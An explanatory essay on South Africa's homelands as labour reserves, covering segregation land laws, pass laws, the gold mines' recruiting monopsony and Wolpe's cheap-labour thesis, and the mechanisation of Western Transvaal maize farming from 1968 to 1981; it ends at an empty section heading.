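# South Africa's homelands as labour reserves, and what happens to people whose work is no longer needed

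## What the homelands were

South Africa's homelands were ten territories on about 13 percent of the country's land. Under apartheid, the system of legal racial rule that lasted from 1948 to 1994, the white government confined most of the Black majority's land rights and political rights to these territories. People there lived largely on wages that relatives earned elsewhere, in white-owned mines, farms and factories. Employers in parts of that economy later stopped needing the workers, and many of the families stayed where the law had put them. The homelands' history therefore bears on the wider question of what happens to a population kept in place for its work when that work is no longer needed.

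The territories went by several names. A *reserve* was land that the law set aside for African occupation, in some places from the colonial period and across the whole country from 1913. The apartheid government called the reserves *homelands* once it had begun to organise them as ethnic territories with their own governments. Critics called them *Bantustans* as an insult. *Labour reserve* is an economic term for any territory whose people live mainly by sending workers to an economy outside it.

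### Land and labour

Colonists who want only a people's land gain when the people leave or die out, as happened in much of the settlement of Australia and North America. Those who want the people's labour have a reason to keep them alive and nearby but short of land, because a family that can feed itself from its own fields does not have to work for anyone else.

Colonists in South Africa fought the Khoikhoi, San, Xhosa, Zulu and Sotho for land and cattle long before any national law on reserves, according to South African History Online's *The Natives Land Act of 1913*. By the end of the nineteenth century, some colonists were also passing laws to secure labour. The Glen Grey Act of 1894, passed in the Cape Colony under Cecil Rhodes, limited how much land a Black family could hold and required that the eldest son inherit it. According to *'Natives' Land Act, 1913*, by the University of Edinburgh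 research project Whites Writing Whiteness, the Act was intended to send people for whom the reserve had no land out to earn wages while they still belonged to the reserve.

The Natives Land Act of 1913 served the two aims through a single definition. Under the Act, reproduced in Politicsweb's *1913 Natives Land Act*, a Black "farm labourer" could live on a white-owned farm if he gave the owner at least ninety days' service a year and paid nothing else. Making a new agreement to pay in cash or a share of the crop was an offence, punishable by a fine of up to £100 or six months in prison. The owner kept the land and got the labour, and the family had a right to stay only as long as he wanted that labour. *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans 2025), a survey of the historical research, describes how well-capitalised white farmers, who still wanted the land, pressed the state to remove the tenants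 as machines arrived after the Second World War.

### The laws, 1913 to 1959

Outside the "scheduled" areas, the 1913 Act stopped Black people from buying or renting land from anyone who was not Black, unless the Governor-General approved. It stopped everyone else from acquiring land inside those areas. Hall (2014), in *The Legacies of the Natives Land Act of 1913*, calls the even-handed wording an illusion, since the scheduled areas covered only about 7 percent of the country. In the Cape Province, where some Black men had the vote, the Act's restrictions on acquiring land did not apply if they would keep a person from qualifying as a voter.

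In September 1913 Edward Dower, the Secretary for Native Affairs, told a few thousand Black farmers at Thaba 'Nchu, in the Orange Free State, that when their sharecropping contracts ran out they could become servants, move to the reserve, or sell their animals for cash. People in the crowd asked where the reserve was. Hall takes the scene from Sol Plaatje, who campaigned against the Natives Land Act and wrote that it had made the Black South African a pariah in the land of his birth. Historians have since found the Act's effects slower and less even than Plaatje's account suggests. Evictions came quickly in the Free State, but elsewhere Black people continued to sharecrop and even buy land for years. Evans follows the historians William Beinart and Peter Delius in treating the Act largely as a statement of intent.

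In 1936 Parliament passed the Native Trust and Land Act. It provided for the purchase of more land to bring the reserves to 13.6 percent of the country, according to the *TRC Final Report* of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of apartheid. Hall notes that the reserves never quite reached even 13 percent. A state trust held the land it acquired, so the people who farmed it did not own it. The companion Representation of Natives Act took Black voters in the Cape off the common roll, which Evans treats as the abolition of their franchise. In its place, Black South Africans got a few white representatives in Parliament and a Natives Representative Council that could only advise and that its own members compared to a toy telephone.

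Land law determined where Black people could farm, and *influx control*, a system of pass laws and permits, determined which of them could live and work in towns. South African History Online's *Apartheid legislation 1850s 1970s* describes how the Natives (Urban Areas) Act of 1923 allowed municipalities to send to the reserves anyone they judged surplus to the labour needs of white households, commerce and industry. Officials were therefore classifying people by their use to employers a quarter of a century before apartheid, though they did not always remove those they judged surplus. Johannesburg applied the law only occasionally until the end of the 1940s, because its industrialists wanted a large pool of available workers. People who were not needed for current jobs could still be useful to employers as a labour reserve. The term *surplus population* refers more strictly to people whose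 work employers do not need at a wage they could live on.

The doctrine behind influx control came from the Stallard Commission of the early 1920s, which recommended that Africans be only temporary workers in the towns, there to "minister to the white man's needs" (quoted in Evans, 2019, *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*). A 1945 law limited Black visitors without special qualifications to 72 hours in town. A 1952 amendment narrowed the exceptions, known as Section 10 rights, to people who had lived in the town since birth, or had worked there for ten years for one employer or fifteen years in all. Another 1952 law, although its title referred to the abolition of passes, replaced the older documents with a single reference book containing the holder's photograph, fingerprints, tax payments and employment record. Black men had to carry it everywhere, and later Black women did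 too.

Meanwhile the government was giving the chiefs more authority. The Native Administration Act of 1927 had let it appoint and dismiss them, and order any Black community or individual to move without notice. The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 made the chiefs part of the state bureaucracy, as heads of "tribal authorities" answerable to Pretoria. The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 recognised eight ethnic units, promised each its own government, and ended what remained of Black representation in the national parliament.

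Evans argues that the homelands took shape piecemeal, without a blueprint, although these laws look like steps in one plan when read in order. The National Party won the 1948 election with a slogan but no scheme for independent homelands. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister behind the 1951 Act and later prime minister, neither foresaw nor wanted ethnic self-government at that time. In 1955 a government commission under F. R. Tomlinson recommended heavy investment in farming and industry to make the reserves viable, but Verwoerd refused to spend on that scale. The South African Institute of Race Relations' *A Survey of Race Relations* recorded that government spokesmen in the same period were still confirming that total territorial separation was not their policy for the foreseeable future. The 1959 Act was a hurried response to Britain, which had just announced self-government for its neighbouring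 territories of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland.

Historians still dispute how far anyone designed the reserves to supply cheap labour. But governments improvised too much for planners to have simply created a pool of workers and later decided what to do with them. White farmers' demands, fear of Black nationalism and pressure from abroad all shaped the reserves, and each government inherited the boundaries and crowding left by earlier ones.

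### Ten territories

The eight units of 1959 grew to ten as ethnic leaders pressed claims and officials redrew boundaries. The provinces below are those of the apartheid period.

| Homeland | Official ethnic group | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transkei | Xhosa | Eastern part of the Cape |
| Ciskei | Xhosa | Eastern part of the Cape, south-west of Transkei |
| KwaZulu | Zulu | Natal |
| Bophuthatswana | Tswana | Western Transvaal, northern Cape and Orange Free State |
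| Lebowa | Northern Sotho | Northern Transvaal |
| Gazankulu | Tsonga | North-eastern Transvaal |
| Venda | Venda | Far north of the Transvaal |
| KaNgwane | Swazi | Eastern Transvaal, beside Swaziland |
| KwaNdebele | Ndebele | Transvaal, north-east of Pretoria |
| Qwaqwa | Southern Sotho | Orange Free State, beside Lesotho |

Most of the homelands were fragmented. Transkei, the largest, was nearly in one piece, but KwaZulu, Lebowa, Ciskei and Bophuthatswana lay scattered among white farms. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1962) records a member of parliament asking how any authority could run a sovereign Zulu state in seven separate pieces. Four homelands later accepted an independence that almost no foreign government recognised.

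The economist Charles Simkins, cited by Evans, estimated that about 4.7 million people lived in the homelands in 1960 and 11.3 million in 1980. Forced removals account for much of the growth. Most residents were women, children and old people, because so many men of working age were away. There was little local industry, roads and railways were poor, and the homeland governments depended on money from Pretoria.

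The land in the reserves could not feed the people living there either. Farming had widely collapsed by the 1930s, and the causes reinforced one another. Too many people shared too little land, so young people, especially men, left for the mines and cities. Their absence left fewer people to plough and made households more dependent on wages. Officials blamed farmers for keeping too many cattle, and from the late 1930s they imposed "betterment" schemes that regrouped homes into villages, separated ploughland from pasture and culled herds. I. B. Tabata, a political organiser who opposed the schemes, argued that the problem was the shortage of land.

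The land figures support Tabata's argument. In 1916 a government commission proposed enlarging the reserves to 12.7 percent of the country. Plaatje calculated, and Hall repeats, that the plan would have given that land to four million Black people and 86 percent of the country to a white farming population of 660,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the crowding in the reserves, because many Black people lived on white farms. White farmers objected even to this plan, and the government shelved it.

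### A household on contract

Mehlolo Tom Rikhoto came from the homeland of Gazankulu. From 1970 he worked as a machine operator in a factory in Germiston, an industrial town east of Johannesburg, and lived in a hostel for contract workers. "A man misses his family in the hostel," he said in *Mehlolo Tom Rikhoto*, an article in the magazine Learn and Teach. In 1973 he married Rosina, and they had four children. She and the children stayed in the homeland, a six-hour train ride away. He sent money every month and saw them for a few weeks a year. Under this system, called *migrant labour*, people worked on contract away from home, left their families behind and were required to return.

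Women in the homelands often had to care for old people as well as children, and these duties and the pass laws meant they could seldom look for work elsewhere. The *upkeep cost* is the cost of keeping a worker and the worker's family alive, including the young and old. Marxist writers call it the cost of reproducing labour-power. Under migrant labour, a large part of it arose in the homeland, far from the factory. Households met it with what farming they could manage and with *transfers*, income that people receive without giving work in exchange. These included money from husbands in town and the state old-age pension, which Parliament had extended to Africans in 1944 at less than a third of the white maximum.

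The law kept Rosina out of Germiston because her husband had no Section 10 rights. Even a man who had these rights could not be sure that his wife would be allowed to stay with him. Veli Willie Komani of Guguletu, in Cape Town, had them, and his wife joined him in May 1974 on a visitor's permit. Officials extended the permit three times but refused another extension in 1975, according to *Pass law test case*, a report on the suit that Komani brought and eventually won.

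By 1980 Rikhoto had worked ten years for one employer, which was enough to give him the right to stay as the statute was worded. But a 1968 regulation required contract workers to return to their homeland every year and sign a new contract. The East Rand Administration Board, which ran influx control in Germiston, argued that ten one-year contracts did not amount to ten years of continuous work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meholo Tom Rikhoto takes on S. African race law* reported in 1981 that the board's counsel told the court the regulation was meant to keep the years from counting as continuous. The state wanted his labour for as long as the factory did, but used the yearly contracts to keep him from gaining the right to stay.

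The arrangement also left him little *bargaining power*, which is what a group can get by threatening to withhold something others need. Rikhoto lost his job after a quarrel with a white man at the factory, and with it his permission to be in town. The pass office told him to go to Gazankulu. He stayed illegally and turned to the Black Sash, a civil rights group that advised people on the pass laws. The factory took him back some weeks later.

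Rikhoto won in court in 1981 and again on appeal in 1983. That June, The Christian Science Monitor's *S. African urban blacks told they may live as families* reported that his family could now live with him. But he needed a house before he could bring Rosina and the children, and Learn and Teach found him at the bottom of the waiting list. According to *Review influx control*, about 143,000 of 800,000 migrant workers had stood to gain from the judgment immediately. But in August 1983 Parliament amended the law so that a contract worker's family could join him only in approved housing, and only if they could prove they had already been living with him before the amendment took effect.

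The state formally lifted the pass laws in 1986. When apartheid ended in 1994, the ten homelands became part of South Africa again. Two decades later, by Hall's figures, 16 million people, about a third of the population, still lived in the former homelands.

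## The gold mines and the reserves: how a labour reserve lowered wages

Mining companies around Johannesburg had hired men on yearly contracts and housed them in hostels, away from their families, since the late nineteenth century, long before Mehlolo Tom Rikhoto worked on the same terms in a Germiston factory. By 1937 the companies employed about 303,000 Black workers and 38,000 white ones, according to *Mining gold and manufacturing ignorance*, McCulloch and Miller's history of lung disease on the mines.

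The mining companies had unusual reasons to worry about wages. They had to dig three tons of ore to get an ounce of gold, and the seams were too narrow for much machinery, so they needed many men. They also had no control over their price, because from 1902 the Bank of England bought all the gold from these fields at a fixed rate, as Glover and Money (2021) explain in *'Not Wholly Justified'*, a study of the mines' dealings with Transkei. White miners had militant unions and in 1913 earned about one and a half times as much as miners in Britain, after allowing for the cost of living. The pay of Black miners was therefore the main cost the companies could hold down.

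### One buyer for labour

Managers noticed early on that workers preferred the mines that paid best, which would have pushed wages up if the mines had competed for workers. But half a dozen large groups controlled the industry and acted together through an employers' organisation, the Chamber of Mines. In 1896 the industry set up a joint agency, later called the Witwatersrand Native Labour Association, to recruit in Mozambique and other territories to the north. In 1912 the Chamber added the Native Recruiting Corporation, which covered South Africa itself and the neighbouring territories under British rule. The agencies offered standard contracts and wages, and the mines stopped bidding against one another. In effect, they became a single buyer of labour, and economists call a market with only one buyer a *monopsony*.

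The Chamber had tried and failed three times before 1912 to establish a monopsony. Private recruiters in Transkei lent men cash or cattle against their future wages, charged the mines high prices for recruits and encouraged men to desert. The government helped the Chamber get past these recruiters. A 1910 law capped advances at £2, and officials cut the number of recruiting licences in Transkei by three quarters between 1912 and 1918.

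South African recruits usually signed on for less than a year, and men from Mozambique and further north for twelve to eighteen months. Breaking the contract was a crime. The men lived in *compounds*, crowded company-owned barracks, and went home when the contract ended. Until 1969 the law allowed a mine to provide family housing for no more than 3 per cent of its Black workers, and for no foreigners. At most a third of the men were South African, so Francis Wilson, in *Quotes from 'Migrant Labour in South Africa'*, estimated that about 1 per cent of the men could qualify.

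From 1928 the Chamber would advance a recruit his rail fare and let him choose his mine once he reached Johannesburg, and by 1937 about half the South African miners came that way. These men still could not make the mines compete over their pay.

The companies might have expected to pay more for such dangerous work. Officials recorded 88,252 deaths of African miners from accident or disease between 1903 and 1920, not including an unknown number who died after going home. In 1918 the mines were 40,000 men short, which would ordinarily force an employer to offer more money. The Chamber instead recruited further afield, eventually as far away as Angola and the borders of Tanganyika. McCulloch and Miller credit much of this expansion to William Gemmill, who ran both agencies and saw that a wider choice of suppliers would keep wages down.

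### Sixty years of wages

The economist Wilson also compiled a long record of Black miners' earnings. In *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969*, first published in 1972, he concluded that their real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, were probably lower in 1969 than in 1911. He attributed this to collusion among the mining groups. Productivity had risen over those decades, but white miners had the bargaining power to take all of the gain.

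South Africans who could earn more elsewhere did so. From the early 1940s South Africans were a minority of the Black workforce on the mines, and by the early 1970s the two largest suppliers were Malawi and Mozambique. Both sources became uncertain in April 1974. A plane crash in Botswana killed 74 Malawian miners that month, and Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, suspended recruitment. The number of Malawians on the mines fell from 108,431 in 1974 to 571 in 1976. The Portuguese dictatorship also fell in April 1974, opening the way to Mozambique's independence. The Chamber feared that a new government there would stop the flow of workers. The new government never did, but the South African government cut recruitment from Mozambique to put pressure on the new state.

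The Chamber turned to the homelands. Glover and Money give the figures from which this table takes its numbers and shares.

| Year | Migrant workers on the gold mines | From South Africa, including the homelands | Share | Real wage of Black miners (1970 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 330,915 | 76,653 | 23% | 136 |
| 1974 | 322,624 | 84,553 | 26% | 196 |
| 1975 | 405,858 | 151,477 | 37% | 290 |
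| 1976 | 428,249 | 232,540 | 54% | 303 |
| 1977 | 531,495 | 330,044 | 62% | 305 |

Real wages in the mines more than doubled in three years, after stagnating for sixty. The mines could afford this because the gold price rose after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price. An ounce went from $36 in 1970 to $613 in 1979. A wave of strikes that began in Durban in 1973 also frightened employers. Above all, the mines had to raise wages to attract South Africans, whom they had managed without for a generation. Rising unemployment helped them recruit, and many of the new miners had previously worked in construction or manufacturing.

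### Wolpe's argument

Collusion explains why no mine offered higher wages before the 1970s, but it doesn't explain how families lived on those wages. Harold Wolpe, an opposition activist who had escaped imprisonment in South Africa and become an academic in Britain, offered an answer in a 1972 article. Beinart and Dubow (1995) reprint a shortened version in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* and judge that the article influenced radical writing on segregation more than any other single work.

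Wolpe started from the upkeep cost, which somebody has to meet over the long run or there will be no more workers. Where workers own no land, wages have to cover it. But a migrant's family in the reserve grew some of its own food, and his relatives cared for the young, the old and the injured. An employer could therefore pay him less than the upkeep cost and still find him, and later his sons, fit for work.

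The Chamber of Mines had said something very similar in evidence to a government commission on miners' wages in the 1940s. It argued for sending men home at the end of their contracts because this let the mines "obtain unskilled labour at a rate less than ordinarily paid in industry". The Chamber warned that if the men stayed in town, they would lose their other means of support and need more money.

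Wolpe identified three conditions that the arrangement needed to work. First, the reserves had to produce enough to contribute substantially to a family's upkeep, but too little for the men to stay at home. Second, land had to be spread among many families, because a landless family had no harvest to add to a wage. Wolpe thought the Natives Land Act of 1913 had helped by stopping white buyers from acquiring what was left of the reserves, an effect he believed most historians had overlooked. Older rules that allowed each man only one plot stopped richer Africans from accumulating land. Third, migrants and their relatives had to keep honouring their obligations to each other, which gave the state a reason to support chiefs and customary law.

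He argued that these conditions could not last. Crowding and the absence of young workers were already weakening farming in the reserves, and the state spent almost nothing to help it. Land and cattle became concentrated in fewer hands. By the late 1940s, nearly a third of families in the Ciskei had no arable land. Meanwhile, more workers were settling permanently in the towns and losing touch with their relatives in the country. The urban share of the African population rose from 12.6 per cent in 1911 to 23.7 per cent in 1946.

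As the contribution from the reserves shrank, wages had to rise or someone had to hold them down. Wolpe saw the strikes, squatter movements and bus boycotts of the 1940s as the start of the fight over this. The governing United Party leaned towards limited reform. The National Party, which beat it in 1948, chose repression. It made African strikes illegal, tightened the pass laws and set up labour bureaux to direct workers to the employers who wanted them. On this account, apartheid kept labour cheap after farming in the reserves had stopped doing so.

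Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs 100 a year to keep a worker and his family, and their plot and animals yield 30. The family can get by on a wage of 70. If the yield falls to 10, the family needs a wage of 90, so the employer has to pay nearly 29 per cent more for the same work. If he goes on paying 70, the family has 80 to live on and is 20 short. Wolpe claims that apartheid let employers go on paying 70.

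Repression ensures that the employer does not cover the gap of 20, but the gap remains, so the family eats less, sends another member out to work, or finds a transfer such as an old-age pension.

In the example, 70 is the lowest wage the family can live on, but an employer may offer more. If the mines had competed for workers, the wage might have been 85 whatever the plot yielded. A good plot also gives a family some bargaining power, because they can refuse bad terms and wait. So reserve farming made very low wages survivable, but something else had to make workers accept them, such as taxes, a shortage of land or an agreement among employers. Wolpe saw part of this when he wrote that reserve output had to stay low enough to drive men out to work. Much of the later criticism concerns the other pressures that made workers accept low wages.

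### What the reserves produced, and when it fell

Wolpe dated the decline of the reserves to the 1920s and relied heavily on government commissions. One of them counted 3.7 million bags of maize in 1934, 1.2 million in 1936 and 3.0 million in 1939. Charles Simkins thought that historians of very different politics had accepted this story of decline too easily. Simkins (1980) tested it in *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*, beginning in 1918 because the first national farm census took place that year.

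The maize figures are little evidence of a trend, because the series is short and the 1936 harvest, in the middle of it, was one of the worst on record in the reserves. By 1939 output had largely recovered.

Maize was also the smaller part of reserve farming. Simkins estimated that livestock accounted for around two thirds of the value of output between the 1920s and the 1960s, a figure that Moll (1988) uses in *No Blade of Grass*, his study of farming in Transkei. Livestock followed a different trend from maize in the 1920s. Between 1918 and 1930 the reserves' total livestock, with sheep and goats converted into their equivalent in cattle, rose by 92 per cent, much faster than the population, which grew from 2.7 million in 1919 to 3.3 million in 1934. After about 1931 herds shrank slightly, even though the government was adding land to the reserves, while the population kept growing and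 passed four million by the early 1950s.

Counting the animals therefore moves the lasting fall to the early 1930s, at least in Transkei. According to Moll, families there had put off a food crisis by ploughing steeper ground and keeping more stock, both of which wore out the soil. Then mining jobs disappeared in the Depression, so less money came home to spend on farming, and the drought of 1932 and 1933 ruined the harvest. Transkei's cattle herd had grown by 8.8 per cent a year in the 1920s. Over the next twenty years it shrank by 0.6 per cent a year, and the surviving animals gave less milk and pulled less weight.

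A later date for the failure of the farms doesn't much weaken Wolpe's argument, and might even strengthen it, since it brings that failure closer to the election of 1948. Evidence from before the period he describes is a bigger problem. In the Mail & Guardian's *1913 land act* (2013), Beinart and Delius write that most of the reserves had already lost their self-sufficiency by 1913 and lived partly on migrants' wages. Together with Moll's figures, this suggests a long decline with better and worse decades, in which it is hard to find a point when the subsidy ran out and apartheid had to replace it. Wolpe would have replied that farming was only half of his explanation for the timing, and that the other half was the rapid growth of towns and factories during the Second World War.

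A further problem is that Wolpe's model treated rural households as if they were all alike, as anthropologists who worked in the region in the 1970s and 1980s complained. White (2025) reviews the debate in *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* and describes how widely households differed in size, income and livestock. In the invented example, an average yield of 30 could mean that one family grows 60 and another has no land and grows nothing. At a wage of 70, the landless family is 30 short of its upkeep from the start. The mines offered standard wages and did not pay a man more because his family had no field, so his own family's harvest cannot explain why his wage stayed at 70.

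### What held wages down

A larger difficulty is that, for three decades before 1974, most of the men whose wages Wolpe wanted to explain came from outside South Africa. Their families farmed in Mozambique, Malawi or Lesotho, where South Africa's reserve laws did not apply. Wolpe knew that up to half the recruits were foreign in the years before 1940. His reasoning still applies to foreign miners, because their households also fed and raised workers at no cost to the mines. But it then becomes an argument about migrant labour across southern Africa, of which the reserves were only one part.

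As Malunga summarises him in *Foreign African migrant labour at the Messina Copper Mines, 1905-1960*, the historian Alan Jeeves argued that low-wage migration survived because employers could draw on the labour of the whole subcontinent. Events in the 1970s support his argument. Real wages doubled between 1973 and 1976, as the price of gold, the militancy of workers and the supply of foreign labour changed. Farming in the homelands did not improve or worsen enough in those years to explain the increase. If rural food production had been setting the wage, wages should have changed at some other time, and more slowly.

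Wolpe's explanation shows how far wages could fall without destroying the workforce. The mines' monopsony, supplied with recruits from a dozen or more territories, explains why they fell that far.

Other historians have doubted that employers created the migrant system alone. Beinart and Dubow describe nineteenth-century chiefs who sent young men out to earn money for firearms, sometimes before any colonial government ruled them. Rural families wanted their men back and found ways to ensure they returned. Belinda Bozzoli, a sociologist, pointed out that the system depended on women staying behind to keep the homestead going, and that African men had their own reasons to want this. The wages were still unfair, but the Chamber of Mines was only partly responsible for men's attachment to their reserves. In the early decades, the mines were exploiting an existing custom as much as they were building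 a system.

Wolpe's claim that the apartheid government was extending the mines' system of migrant labour to the whole economy has also lost some support. Factory owners often wanted experienced workers who stayed, and they needed customers with money to spend. Doug Hindson and Deborah Posel, whose work Beinart and Dubow summarise, found that officials tried to divide settled townspeople from rural migrants and manage each group separately. Rikhoto's long fight over Section 10 rights was an attempt to move from the second group to the first. Wolpe's description still fits those who remained classed as migrants rather well.

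### Who wanted the Land Act

Wolpe called the effects of the 1913 Act on the labour supply "possibly unintended", but other Marxist historians, as Evans recounts, saw a mining lobby behind the Act. Recent work attributes it more to white farmers who wanted to be rid of African competitors, and to officials and reformers in the British imperial tradition who believed they were protecting African land.

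Farmers had good reason to press for a law. The historians Beinart and Delius point out in the Mail & Guardian that landowners were competing for workers with the mines and the growing cities, both of which paid more. An African family that could rent land or farm it for a share of the crop did not have to accept a farmer's wage. The Natives Land Act of 1913 was meant to keep such families on the farms and turn them from tenants into labourers. That purpose conflicts with the idea that the law was written for the mines, which could not recruit labourers tied to farms. In *The Historical Context and Legacy of the Natives Land Act of 1913* (2014), Beinart and Delius add that the Act took no land directly from Africans, and that its most immediate effect was to weaken Black tenants on white farms.

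Farmers' interests differed. According to South African History Online's *Intervention from Above*, many smaller white farmers depended on the income from their sharecroppers and did not want to lose them, which is one reason the Act's effects were so uneven. After 1948, commercial farmers who were short of workers were an important part of the National Party's support, and they stood to gain from how the party's labour bureaux distributed men.

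A third view is that the 1913 bill was meant mainly to segregate land, rather than to serve farmers or mines. In *South African Territorial Segregation*, Feinberg and Horn counted what members of parliament said about it. Of the forty-five who spoke in the House of Assembly, at least seventeen referred to the bill's "principle", and all but two of those took it to be the separation of the races by separate ownership and occupation of land. Another seven called segregation the main purpose. Feinberg and Horn conclude that many supporters wanted above all to stop Africans from buying farms. Speeches are imperfect evidence, because a member with an interest in cheap labour might prefer to talk about principle. Still, the count makes it hard to argue that parliament saw the bill as a way to supply the mines with workers.

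The evidence that the mines shaped the law is much stronger for workers' movements than for land. McCulloch and Miller write that the state passed its strict pass laws at the request of the Chamber of Mines. Governments also sent successive drafts of mining legislation to a committee of the Chamber for comment. If the industry could help write the rules for people who left the reserves, it did not need to design the reserves themselves.

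A system can serve employers without their having planned it, as Wolpe's defenders usually argue. But the benefit alone does not explain why the system persists, just as the benefit to farmers does not explain why rain falls. The argument also has to show that people recognised the benefit and acted to preserve it. The Chamber's evidence to the wages commission shows that mine owners recognised it, and Glover and Money supply a case of them acting on it.

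For much of the century the Chamber held back part of many miners' wages until their contracts ended, and the men never received the interest. The interest on South African recruits' wages went into a fund for "welfare" in their home areas, run by a board of mining representatives and government officials. In Transkei the fund paid for chiefs' installation ceremonies and gave several chiefs an office desk with the recruiting agency's plaque on it. It supported schools for disabled children but consistently refused to support schools for able-bodied children or projects that might have created local jobs. Glover and Money conclude that the mines were using the men's own money to protect the supply of unskilled labour. They infer this motive partly from the pattern of spending, which lasted for decades.

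### Created for labour, kept for labour, or useful for it

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. One, that white governments created the reserves to supply labour, is wrong as a general account. Many reserves were what remained of African chiefdoms after conquest, and some contained the chiefdoms' old heartlands. In Natal, officials left chiefs in charge largely because the colonial state was weak and depended on taxing African farmers, although they also wanted African labour. Some laws, including the Glen Grey Act of 1894, did have labour as a stated aim, but they altered reserves that already existed.

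The claim that the reserves were kept to supply labour has better support, especially for the mines. Mining companies argued for the system before a commission and spent money to sustain it. The state's reasons were more mixed. Moll stresses that the reserves also divided Africans politically, kept families out of the towns and made it harder for workers to organise. A government could value these effects even if it didn't care about miners' wages. In the 1950s, as farming income shrank and people left for the cities anyway, political control became the more explicit purpose.

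The best supported of the three claims is that the reserves had the effect of supplying cheap labour, whether or not anyone planned it. By 1970 migrants' wages made up 70 per cent of Transkei's national product. The gold mines had filled most of their jobs with foreigners for a generation, yet they were able to more than quadruple their South African workforce between 1973 and 1977 because so many men in the homelands had no other way to earn a living.

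## The maize farms of the Western Transvaal: machines replace workers from the homelands, 1968 to 1981

In the mid-1970s, white maize farmers were hiring fewer and fewer people from the homelands, even as the gold mines were hiring more men from there. Maize probably employed more people than any other kind of farming in South Africa, and in most years the Western Transvaal, west of Johannesburg, grew the most. Its farmers brought in teams of seasonal workers every year, most of them from Bophuthatswana, the Tswana homeland, parts of which lay near the farms. By 1981 machines and chemicals had replaced most of these workers.

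The economist Michael de Klerk visited 61 farms in six districts in February and March 1982 and collected figures going back to 1968. He reported the results in a master's thesis, *Technological change and employment in South African agriculture* (1983), and in two 1984 papers, *Seasons That Will Never Return* and *Mechanizing Farming*. He asked about reaping, delivery and weeding because these were the only tasks for which farmers still hired large numbers of seasonal workers in 1968.

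De Klerk's 61 farms were not a random sample. He matched them to the census by size and location as well as he could, but he probably included too many very large farms, which would exaggerate the spread of machines and understate the jobs that remained. Some farmers could give figures only for the later years, and the farmers had an interest in how the changes were portrayed. He generally could not interview workers on the farms, so he went to Transkei and asked seasonal workers who had worked on four of them the same questions about jobs and pay. Most of their answers closely matched their employers'. The check was small, but it makes serious distortion less likely.

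### Reaping, delivery and weeding

Until the late 1950s, workers reaped all of the region's maize by hand. They walked down the rows, broke the heads off the stalks and carried them in a container. A team might have anywhere from ten to two hundred people. Tractors took the heads to a threshing machine, where two men fed them into the hopper. The combine harvester, which reached South Africa in the 1950s, reaped and threshed in one operation. Most farmers bought the simpler kind, which a tractor pulled and powered. They still hired people to pick up the heads the combine had left behind, but this gleaning took far fewer workers and was light enough for children.

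Delivery was the heaviest work. The threshing machine emptied its grain into sacks, which weighed 90 kilograms when full, and 70 in later years. Workers weighed each sack, topped it up and sewed it closed. Then four men, one at each corner, lifted it to two more on the truck. A farm usually needed at least ten young, strong men for this, and the sacks had to be lifted again at the depot. From the early 1960s the farmers' co-operatives built concrete silos. Grain could then run from the threshing machine or the combine straight into a trailer, and from the trailer through a grid into the silo, leaving only work that one person with a shovel could do.

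Hoeing was lighter and less urgent than reaping. Women and children did most of it, usually the families of permanent workers who lived on the farm. Weedkiller, which a tractor could spray at planting time, replaced much of this work, though smaller teams still hoed the weeds that survived.

The table gives de Klerk's figures for the first and last years of the survey. "Outside workers" are those who did not live on white farms.

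| | 1968 | 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize area harvested by combine | 25–30% | about 95% |
| Crop delivered in bulk | 54% | nearly all (by 1977) |
| Crop area sprayed with weedkiller | 15% | about 95% |
| Harvest places per 1,000 hectares, outside workers | about 100 | fewer than 20 |
| Harvest places per 1,000 hectares, families on white farms | 10 | 16 |
| Weeding places per 1,000 hectares, outside workers | 22 | 6 |
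| Weeding places per 1,000 hectares, families on white farms | 36 | 17 |

Across the six districts, about 105,000 people found seasonal work in 1968 and between 40,000 and 45,000 in 1981. These totals are rough. The rates per 1,000 hectares are a better guide, and because the area under maize hardly changed, they show fairly well how many jobs disappeared. The average harvest job also shortened from ten weeks to eight and a half. The 1981 crop was the largest on record, so an ordinary year would probably have offered even less work.

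De Klerk attributes about 37 percent of the lost seasonal jobs to combines, 32 percent to weedkillers, 24 percent to a reorganisation of hand harvesting, 7 percent to bulk handling, and less than 1 percent to the switch from tractor-drawn to self-propelled combines. The reorganisation needed no new machinery. Farmers had been moving the threshing machine from field to field, and they saved a good deal of labour by keeping it in one place and bringing the maize to it.

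### The last job that needed strong men

The 7 percent figure understates the importance of bulk handling. More than half the crop was already going to the silos in bulk in 1968, so some sack-handling jobs had disappeared before the count began. Bulk handling also changed what a farmer could gain from a combine.

As long as maize left the farm in sacks, a farmer who bought a combine still needed a gang of strong men at harvest. The families living on his farm could not supply enough of them, so he had to go to the homelands and negotiate for workers. Once maize no longer left in sacks, he needed mainly gleaners. The wives and children of his permanent workers could do this work, so he no longer had to recruit in the homelands.

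De Klerk suggests that strength and stamina are a kind of skill when a task requires them and too few people will supply them at the wage offered. This skill had given communities in the reserves some bargaining power, but bulk handling and combines made the skill worthless. People who do the last manual step in a process can delay everything else, but they lose that power when a machine takes over the step. Human workers could have the same temporary power in scenarios where robots cannot yet do every task.

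In 1968, 66 of every 100 seasonal harvest workers came from Bophuthatswana and about 10 came from the families of permanent farm workers. By 1981, 44 came from Bophuthatswana and almost 50 from those families. Nearly all harvesting teams included men in 1968, but about 40 percent did in 1981. Over the same period, the share of teams that included children rose from 30 to 65 percent.

The new workers were also cheaper. Almost all the outside workers were paid a share of the crop, which earned gleaners roughly R3.50 a day in 1981. Farmers who paid a daily cash wage gave an average of R1.54, and with two exceptions they paid this way only to families living on the farm. De Klerk can only imagine that most of these women and children had "in some way to be coerced" into the work. It was hard for them to refuse because their homes depended on the job of a husband or father, whereas a woman in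 Bophuthatswana could turn down work without losing her house.

Combines then gave farmers a reason to use weedkillers. Farmers with combines tended to plant maize in rows three feet apart instead of seven. Once the plants had grown, a tractor could not plough out the weeds between such narrow rows, and even hoeing was difficult, so spraying made sense. Farm families had gained a few jobs in the harvest, but they lost more than half their jobs in weeding.

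### Why farmers waited

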